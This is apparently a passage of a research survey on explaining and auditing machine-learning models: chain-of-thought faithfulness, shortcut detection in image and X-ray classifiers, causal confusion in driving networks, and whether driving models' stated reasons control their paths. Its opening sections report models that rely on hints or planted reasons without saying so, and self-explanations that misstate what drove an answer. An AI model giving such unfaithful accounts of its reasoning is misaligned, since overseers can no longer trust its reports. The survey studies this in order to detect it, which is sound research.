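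*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these answers, depending on the model. This rate was lower for hints that appealed to a user's opinion (53.9%) than for most other kinds. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

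A keyword search found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so people who read only the answer would miss most of these signs. However, a keyword may show only that a model mentioned a hint, not that it admitted relying on it. The rates also depend on the grader. Three automatic methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints about a user's opinion, some of them agreed barely more often than chance.

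*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted reasons in models' chains of thought, such as a sentence about avoiding Lincoln in the answer. This often changed the answer, so the written reasoning influenced the output. But when asked to explain the change, the models seldom mentioned the planted reason, even though it was written in their chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed plausible reasons 35.3% of the time and blatantly objectionable ones 5.1% of the time.

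### Evidence that self-explanations help

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because newer models follow the hints less often. They also argue that these tests are used to find failures rather than to measure what an explanation reveals about the model. They therefore measured normalised gain for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

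Eighteen models made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other language models then predicted each model's judgement on a second case from the same data set, which differed from the first in at most two features. Self-explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, with normalised gains of 11 to 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help, whether or not it came from the model that made the judgement. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Self-explanations do seem to contain some information about the model that other models' explanations lack, but most of the benefit did not depend on it.

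Between 5 and 15% of the self-explanations were highly misleading, in that all five predictors got the related case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. The gain is an average, so it offers little assurance about any single explanation. The tasks were also ordinary, with no obvious incentive for a model to conceal anything.

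### When a language model can replace the participants

All the predictors in that study were language models. Their gains show that the explanations contain useful information, but people may not be able to use it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants saw the explanations in the second phase, so practice may explain some of the added confidence.

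Language models gained much more from the same kind of explanations, about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge model and 30 for a weaker one. These figures cover more questions and explanations from three models. The judges could also decline to predict, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random yes-or-no answers.

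Chen, Zhong and colleagues had found better agreement between GPT-4 and people. On one task, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and on another it did slightly better (0.30 against 0.27). An older model, GPT-3, did much worse on both. The difference from Hong and Roth's result may be partly because the researchers asked only what answer an explanation logically implied and required people to pass a qualification test.

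A language model is therefore a reasonable substitute for human participants when the question is what a text implies and a sample of human answers confirms that the two agree. Neither study tested whether explanations overload language models or make them too confident in the way they do people, so a language model is a poor substitute for measuring those effects.

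## Finding shortcuts in image and medical classifiers

An explanation may help people find a particular fault in a model even if it does little to help them predict the model's outputs. To find a shortcut, an investigator explains the model's outputs for many inputs, groups similar explanations, and checks whether any group suggests that the model uses an unwanted cue. The investigator then adds the cue to some inputs and removes it from others to see whether the output changes. This step is essential because a high attribution score doesn't reliably show that a model depends on a cue. The investigator also tests the model on data from another source.

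### Grouping heat maps with SpRAy

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared two models that detect 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a standard photo dataset. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older kind of model that is not trained end to end. It describes small patches of an image using hand-designed features, summarises these in a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector, and applies a linear classifier to it.

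The two models detected horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. Average precision measures how well a model ranks photographs with the object above those without it. But heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed that the models used different evidence. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

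Checking heat maps one at a time takes too long for a large data set, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes an LRP heat map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and clusters them by how similar they are to one another.

The investigator estimates the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of a matrix that the program builds from the similarities. If the maps formed four completely separate clusters, the four smallest eigenvalues would be 0 and the fifth would be larger. Real clusters are not completely separate, so the investigator looks for a large gap between one eigenvalue and the next. A person then inspects the clusters and decides whether each represents a sensible way to recognise the object.

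SpRAy found four clusters of horse photographs for the Fisher-vector classifier. In one cluster, the heatmaps highlighted horses and riders, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. In the other two, they highlighted the source tag. One of these contained upright photographs and the other contained wide ones, probably because the tag covers a different part of the shrunken heatmap in each format.

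Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing photographs. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier detected a horse.

The neural network had an advantage because it had already been trained on many animal images from ImageNet, but SpRAy found a shortcut in it too. The network needs square images, so a program filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue areas, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing how the program filled the space strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through heat maps for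 all 20 classes by hand.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a misleading cue. It worked less well when the cue was complicated or when few images lacked it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) makes SpRAy's clusters easier to inspect by plotting every heat map as a point in two dimensions.

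Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, separate shortcut evidence from legitimate evidence before they form the groups. They compare attributions from three models: the model under audit, a model trained to predict a suspected attribute such as the patient's sex, and a reference model trained on data in which that attribute is roughly balanced. Let *u*, *v* and *w* be the rankings of image regions by these three models' attributions. If *û* and *v̂* are the best linear predictions of *u* and *v* from *w*, then

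shortcut score = correlation between (*u* − *û*) and (*v* − *v̂*)

A high score means the audited model and the attribute model emphasise similar regions in a way that the reference model doesn't explain. Achara and colleagues group the images by which regions contribute to this score and to a corresponding score for legitimate evidence. On five data sets, including chest X-rays and skin images, the groups had different error rates, so an auditor could inspect the riskiest images first. However, the auditor has to know which attribute to suspect and have labels for it.

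### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that in many of the training sets, all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly.

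To test how much this mattered, DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks. They took the positive X-rays from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones from a collection of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the other data, even though their positive and negative images came from the same region.

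The researchers then checked for other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, and the drop remained when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

The researchers used expected gradients to find out what the networks relied on. This method is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, which here were X-rays of patients without COVID-19. Some of the resulting heat maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. But the maps also often highlighted the diaphragm, the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added to the image, and its edges.

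They also trained a generative model to turn negative X-rays into realistic positive ones and vice versa. The model changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it often changed the side markers and image borders too. These changes show which differences a network could use, whether or not the diagnostic networks used them.

DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand. In one test, they swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image and measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability. The log odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million. For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive image's log odds by more than the marker swap did,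 and only four raised the negative image's by more.

In another test, moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. All these figures come from individual X-rays, so they show how large the effect can be rather than how large it usually is.

Even good results at another hospital don't rule out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not been trained on. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a network could do well at both by using sex as a shortcut. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest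 Radiographs*, shortcut learning is a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use.

Investigators can also search the data itself for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one known property, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive X-rays from negative ones, a diagnostic model could learn to use the same property. COVIDx, an open collection put together by computer scientists, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. The method can only find shortcuts in properties that someone has built a detector for.

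### Searching for groups of inputs that fail

An investigator without a particular suspicion can search for groups of inputs on which the model does badly, known as error slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice *S* as a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a threshold ε:

E[loss | *S*] > E[loss] + ε

A person should also be able to tell what the images in a slice have in common. The search for slices needs data the model was not trained on, because deep networks make few mistakes on their training data.

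*HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two ways to search for patterns in a model's errors. Early methods usually cluster the model's failures, and then a person or a captioning model describes each cluster. More recent methods first use a multimodal model to tag every image with attributes, such as "night" or "snow", and then look for combinations of tags with many errors.

The second approach involves many combinations of tags. Twenty tags give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and some of these will have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of all images and each triple covers 20 images. About 18 of the triples would have an error rate of at least 20% even if the tags had nothing to do with the errors. An investigator should therefore check any high-error slice on new images.

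*GH-ESD* (2025) starts with a hypothesis about what causes errors. It scores how well each case fits the hypothesis and checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. A steady increase is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than a single group with a high error rate, but it is still only a correlation.

Achara and colleagues note that a slice shows which images a model gets wrong but doesn't necessarily reveal the cue responsible. Searching for errors also can't find a shortcut that causes no errors in the available data.

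### Spurious features across ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for shortcuts that test accuracy can miss. They call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger a class on its own, without the object. For example, several networks classified pictures of bird feeders as hummingbirds. Hummingbird feeders appear in the ImageNet training set only in pictures labelled "hummingbird", so relying on them doesn't necessarily lower a network's accuracy on similar test images.

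For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues multiplied the activations in a network's second-to-last layer by their weights for that class, then found the principal components of these products over the training images. The class score is a constant plus the sum of the components' contributions, so they could examine each component separately. For hummingbirds, one component corresponded to the feeder, which was visible in 15% of the training images.

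A program selected ten components for each class. For each component, it changed a plain grey image to increase the component's contribution. A person examined the resulting image, the five training images with the highest contributions, and Grad-CAM maps, and marked the component as spurious if these mainly showed something other than the object. The researchers used a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because an ordinary network would have produced noise instead of recognisable pictures.

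Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. An earlier search found 630 in 357 classes, but it used a different network, examined single neurons and had looser criteria. So neither figure is a complete count of ImageNet's shortcuts.

To confirm that the features were harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. Networks classified graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They classified bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

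A new test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 of the features, showing the spurious feature without the class object. A network's score is its average AUC for telling these photographs from pictures of the class, so a network that ignored the features would score 1. A ConvNeXt-L network trained only on the standard ImageNet classes scored 0.803. A version first trained on a larger ImageNet collection scored 0.910, perhaps because flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus are separate classes in that collection. The most accurate classifier in the main comparison, with an accuracy of 89.8%, scored 0.919.

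The researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four chosen networks misclassified, so the scores are better for comparing networks than for estimating how often such mistakes happen in practice.

### Planting faults on purpose

When investigators find a shortcut in a real model, they don't know how many others they have missed. If they plant known faults, they can measure how often a method succeeds. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 attribution methods this way, using four kinds of fault.

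The first fault was a misleading background. The researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown backgrounds without any animal, it labelled the skies "bird" and the bamboo forests "dog" 97% of the time, so it had learned the shortcut. The heat maps did highlight the background.

Heat maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared heat maps of the same images between networks trained with the right labels and networks trained with the wrong ones. The maps had a structural similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, which is too similar for anyone to spot the wrong labels from them.

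The third fault was a network with some of its weights reset to random values. Guided Backprop and several related methods produced almost the same maps as before the reset, as in the earlier randomisation tests. The last fault was applying a network to a kind of image it had not been trained on. Some of the resulting maps looked normal, even though the ranking of the pixels had often changed completely.

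In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers and decided whether to recommend dog-breed classifiers for sale. They mostly rejected classifiers with wrong labels or reset weights, but because of the wrong predictions rather than the heat maps. They were less sure about the classifier that relied on the background. Most said its maps did not highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended it.

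### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

The participants' uncertainty matters because developers usually don't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one cue to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

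To check whether a model had learned the cue, the researchers added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class. To count as clean, a model had to do this for less than 10% of the images for every cue.

They tested four attribution methods by comparing heat maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's maps had a similarity score of 0.65 to 0.81. The clean model's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61, although that model did not use the tag. For dogs, the plain gradient's maps were closer to the ideal map for the clean model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence of a fault. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

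TCAV, which tests the effect of a concept the user names, detected the tag and the stripes and gave fewer false alarms, but it also had trouble with the blur. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results revealed none of the three shortcuts.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median answers for the faulty classifier were:

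| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Even without a warning, explanations made people less willing to recommend the faulty classifier, but only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it.

These results are compatible with the successes on horses and chest X-rays. In those cases, the investigators could see the source tags and side markers in the images, and they didn't rely on heat maps alone. Erasing a tag would have exposed the false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, because the clean model's output would have stayed nearly the same. But editing an image only helps someone who already suspects a particular cue, and heat maps are unlikely to reveal a cue as diffuse as a blur.

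### Replies and newer tests

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against the general conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing very different kinds of explanation on this task. It matters whether a person or a program does the detecting, because explanations of faulty and clean models may differ in ways that a program can measure but a person looking at a single model would not notice.

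The choice of attribution method may also matter. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) plants a shortcut in a model and runs faithfulness tests on that model to decide which method is most likely to reveal the shortcut. A smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients did better on these tests than the ordinary version.

Experimenters can also vary how often a planted cue occurs. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured square to between 0 and 100% of the dog pictures in a small training set, at 17 levels, and trains a new network at each level. Adding the same square to pictures of ships may then make the network output "dog". For a misclassified ship, the method finds the training image that contributed most to the error and highlights the responsible pixels in it. The experimenter can then measure how many highlighted pixels lie inside the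 square. This test can show how common a shortcut must be before a network learns it and before the explanation reveals it, though a bright square is much easier to see than a blur.

Recent work also uses AI models to identify possible shortcuts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on representations of chest X-ray patches. A judge model receives a row of X-rays, with the patches that most strongly activate one SAE feature highlighted, and rates the feature from 0 (clear evidence of the disease) to 10 (clearly spurious). One known shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier that relies on drains would do well on patients already receiving treatment but could miss those who still need it. The judge's instructions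 list drains and many other suspicious objects, but also allow it to report anything outside the pneumothorax. A high rating marks a cue as medically irrelevant but doesn't show that the classifier uses it, so someone still has to test the cue's effect on the output.

### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images have an additional source of shortcuts, because the question may reveal the answer. *TopoPerception* (2025) distinguishes this from statistical shortcuts, such as two objects that usually appear together. An investigator can check whether the question reveals the answer by asking it without the image. If the model still answers correctly, its score is a poor measure of how well it perceives images.

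*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) studies statistical shortcuts that models learned from ordinary training data rather than from a planted cue. The researchers took questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and used people, other models and altered images to identify errors caused by misleading associations. For each of the 124 types of error they found, they kept one realistic question from the existing benchmarks and added ten synthetic ones, for a total of 1,364. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. The questions are much harder than a typical sample because they came from one model's mistakes, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The result shows that broadly trained models still learn shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how often current models fail because of them.

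*MVI-Bench* (2025) compares each normal image with a misleading version, so a wrong answer on the misleading version can be traced to what changed. Very few of its cases involve spurious correlations. The paper criticises other visual question answering tests for checking only whether the answer is right, since a model can answer correctly without using the relevant part of the image.

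## Explaining networks that drive cars from camera images

A driving network's output affects the next image it receives, unlike an image classifier's. After a small steering error, the camera shows the road from a slightly different position. Errors can build up and take the car into situations that never occurred in the training data. Recorded video cannot fully test for this, because its images depend on the human driver's actions rather than the network's.

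### PilotNet and the shifted objects

PilotNet, a network from the chip company NVIDIA, turns a single image from a front-facing camera into a steering command. The command is 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres, so it is 0.01 for a bend with a radius of 100 metres and 0 for a straight road. Engineers trained PilotNet on recordings of human driving. They also added altered images that simulate a car off-centre or at the wrong angle, paired with commands that would steer it back to the middle of the lane.

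*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) presents a method designed to find which parts of the image determine the steering, and to run fast enough for use in the car. The method averages the channels in each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers into one map. It then enlarges the top map to the size of the one below, multiplies the two position by position, and repeats this down to the input image. A pixel is bright only if the activations above it are strong in every layer. Averages of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 multiply to 0.36, but a 0 in any layer makes the product 0.

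The maps highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars. On roads without markings, they highlighted parked cars or the grass at the roadside. They did not highlight the nearly horizontal line of a pedestrian crossing.

These maps look plausible, but the method doesn't use PilotNet's last three layers, which turn the convolutional activations into a steering command. If someone replaced those layers with ones that always steered straight ahead, the maps would stay the same. Bojarski and colleagues therefore needed separate evidence that the highlighted objects controlled the steering, and tested this on 200 images:

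1. They selected all pixels above a brightness threshold in the map and extended this region by 30 pixels.
2. They shifted only this region sideways, left the rest of the image in place, and recorded the change in PilotNet's steering command.
3. They shifted only the rest of the image and left the highlighted region in place.
4. They shifted the whole image, as a reference for how much the steering could change.

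Shifting the highlighted region changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change was proportional to the size of the shift. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together controlled most of the steering. It is weaker evidence for the exact maps, because the extra 30 pixels included much of the surroundings and the researchers did not compare the result with other regions of the same size. The test also doesn't separate the objects, so it cannot show whether PilotNet relied on the lane marking or the parked car beside it. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) reports that the network by then produced lane boundaries and a path instead of a single steering command, so safety drivers could check its output directly on a screen.

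### Filtering an attention map

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) tested highlighted regions one at a time. Their network divides the image into a 10-by-20 grid and computes an attention weight for each cell. The weights add up to 1, and the network multiplies each cell's activations by its weight before computing the steering. Adding attention hardly changed the accuracy. On three driving video datasets, the average steering error ranged from 1.18 to 4.19 degrees with attention and from 1.27 to 4.12 degrees for a similar network without it.

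A high weight means only that the network passed on a cell's activations, and later layers may still ignore them. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes where road signs often stand. The network has to process them to find out that they aren't signs. To find such regions, a program samples 500 points, with more points where attention is high, and groups nearby points into clusters. It draws an outline around each cluster, blacks out the pixels inside and runs the network again. If the prediction hardly changes, the program deletes the region from the map. This removed 62% of the regions on one data set and 58% on another.

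Like other forms of occlusion, the filter may delete both lane markings if either one is enough to keep the car in its lane. But the high share of deleted regions shows that unfiltered attention maps are a poor guide to what affects the steering. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added ordinary attention to another driving network, ChauffeurNet, and found that the maps were too vague to make the network easier to interpret.

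### Causal confusion

PilotNet learned to imitate what a human driver did in the same situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described a kind of shortcut that is especially harmful in imitation learning. Suppose the camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can then learn to brake when the light is on, even though braking is what turns on the light. If the dashboard is covered, the same network has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

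A hypothetical recording shows why the test score favours the wrong rule. In one minute of video at 10 frames per second, the driver brakes once, for 30 of the 600 frames. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, and scores 99.7%. A network that brakes in response to the pedestrian, but starts and stops three frames late, is wrong in six frames and scores 99.0%. On the road, this network stops for the pedestrian, while one that follows the light never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking would turn it on.

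Additional input can make a driving network worse if it reveals what the driver has just done. De Haan and colleagues showed this effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In the games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. With this addition, the networks needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but played worse.

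They also cite an earlier driving experiment by other researchers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. The number of collisions varied a lot, but the network that received positions also drove a shorter distance and needed more interventions.

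To find the cause, someone has to change the suspected cue independently of everything else. In the made-up recording, the driver brakes in 29 of the 30 frames (97%) with the light on. But the light doesn't cause the braking, so if someone switched it on at random moments, the driver would brake in only about 5% of those frames, the same as in the recording overall.

De Haan and colleagues turned this idea into a search over the 2ⁿ possible sets of causes among *n* inputs. They train one network for all of these sets by hiding a random set of inputs at each training step and giving the network a list of the hidden ones. They then run the network with different inputs hidden and record how well it performs. Suppose it scores 10 when it receives only the pedestrian, 2 with both the pedestrian and the light, and 0 otherwise. Including the pedestrian raises the average score from 0 to 6, while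 including the light lowers it from 5 to 1. The method fits a weight for each input to such scores, so it keeps the pedestrian and drops the light without trying every combination.

In a second version, the expert says what to do in situations where the different sets of inputs lead to the most disagreement, such as a clear road with the light on. This version worked on the two simple control tasks but not on the Atari games. The first version worked on both the control tasks and the games, usually within tens of trial runs on the control tasks. In Pong, it kept the inputs that represented the ball and paddles and dropped those that represented the added number.

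The search requires each input to represent one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs of one task with a random rotation, the results got worse, much as rotating AlexNet's activations made its units harder to interpret. They tested the method only in simple artificial settings. Letting a network act on a wrong cause is safe only in a simulator.

Later remedies are narrower. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with networks that copy the previous action, but needs no trial runs. *GABRIL* (2025) steers training towards the relevant parts of the image, using recordings of where people looked. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that causal confusion is still unsolved, and notes that some researchers instead blame the feedback between a network's actions and its later inputs. Apart from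 repeatedly asking an expert, which is a general but laborious remedy, each form of causal confusion has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another.

### Driving models that state a reason

Some recent driving systems generate a written reason before they plan a path. They are vision-language-action models, which combine a language model that accepts images with a component that outputs movements. For example, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) might output text explaining that the car is slowing down for a red light, and then output the car's path for the next six seconds.

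NVIDIA trained the model to write explanations using 700,000 short video segments labelled with reasons. Human labellers first watch only the two seconds before a decision and mark anything that could influence it. Then they watch the next six seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list and write a reason that mentions only what they marked. This prevents them from citing events that the driver could not yet have seen. A language model such as GPT-5 labels most of the segments in a similar way. But neither the labellers nor the language model had access to the driver's actual reasons, so the trained model learns to write reasons that seem right to an observer.

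After learning to imitate these texts and paths, the model goes through reinforcement learning with three rewards. A second model grades the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference reason. A rule-based program checks whether the path matches the stated action in both speed and direction, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The third reward covers the path itself, including collisions and closeness to the human driver's path. NVIDIA reports these results for a small version of the model:

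| Training | Grade of the text | Agreement of text and path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With the text reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With the text and agreement rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| With all three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

Rewarding only the text improved the reasons but made them agree less with the path. An agreement of 0.85 is a large improvement, but it was measured with the same kind of check that the training rewarded.

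Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, manually checked 150 reasons that a later model, Alpamayo 1.5, gave for its driving. They judged 50 unreliable, mostly because the reason cited something that was absent from the scene or that the images did not support. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path. About 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign. These percentages rest on only nine unsafe paths, and the researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the rates may differ in ordinary driving.

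*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement on direction. When Alpamayo 1.5's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. For another model, AutoVLA, the figure was 187 of 202 on a different data set. The choice of measure may explain part of Alpamayo's low figure, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. Yu and colleagues found that measuring the path relative to the lane made automatic checks more accurate.

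### Changing the reason to see whether the path follows

Even perfect agreement between the stated reason and the path would not show that the reason determines the path. Alpamayo's path component receives the internal representations of the images and the text, so it could plan from the images alone while the text describes the same plan. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls agreement necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It also reports that, in 200 samples from Alpamayo models, reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

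*Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the camera images of Alpamayo-R1. When the disturbance changed the model's stated reason, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. But a severe disturbance could change both the reason and the path without one affecting the other, so this is only a correlation.

A direct way to test whether a model's text affects its planned path is to replace the text and leave everything else unchanged. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in a driving simulator. On an empty road, they gave Alpamayo 1.5 a text about a pedestrian or a stopped car, and the distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by 0.35 to 0.39 metres. A text about accelerating raised it by 0.08 metres. When they kept supplying the text about a stopped car while the model drove, it had covered 20 metres less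 than usual after about six seconds. Putting the model's own text back in did not change its planned path, so the replacement procedure itself did not cause these effects.

Another model, ORION, had the highest agreement between text and driving in the tests, but its path did not depend on what the text meant. One of its own texts shortened the planned distance by 0.44 metres on average, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres. A text of only the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. An engineer who measured only agreement would have picked ORION as the more faithful model.

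Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on recordings of real roads. They reversed or replaced the stated decision and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For Alpamayo 1.5, the edits moved the path 14 to 19% as much as blanking all the cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had a larger effect than changing its content.

Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's text strong, while Manalu and colleagues call it weak, but their results are compatible. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and the largest effect of an edit, 19%, still moved the end of the path by about 2 metres. The simulator probably exaggerates the text's influence, because Alpamayo learned from real video and its vision may work less well on simulated images, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper bounds. Both studies found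 that the meaning of the text affects the path, but neither found that the text fully determines it.

The effect was generally weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo 1.5 received. Manalu and colleagues say this training is the only difference between the two models, but Nguyen and colleagues also list more training data and a stronger language model, so the cause is uncertain.

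Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object cited in a model's explanation. The new explanations never described the removed object as still present, so they did depend on the scene. But the new path did not always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation was first that it would move right to avoid a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the explanation was that it would move left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same.

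*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) described such changes in words instead. It tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, on questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. For some questions, the driving models also had to plan a path for the changed scene. Accuracy on the questions was uncorrelated with accuracy on the paths, so a model that correctly answers that the car would stop for a red light may still plan a path through it.

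## Tracing a language model's unwanted behaviour to its cause

Editing a prompt can show which words trigger a language model's bad answer, but the cause often lies in the model's training. Developers want to find that cause because it may also produce other faults that nobody has noticed. Researchers can test their methods on a model in which they planted the fault, as they can with shortcuts in image classifiers.

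### A hidden objective

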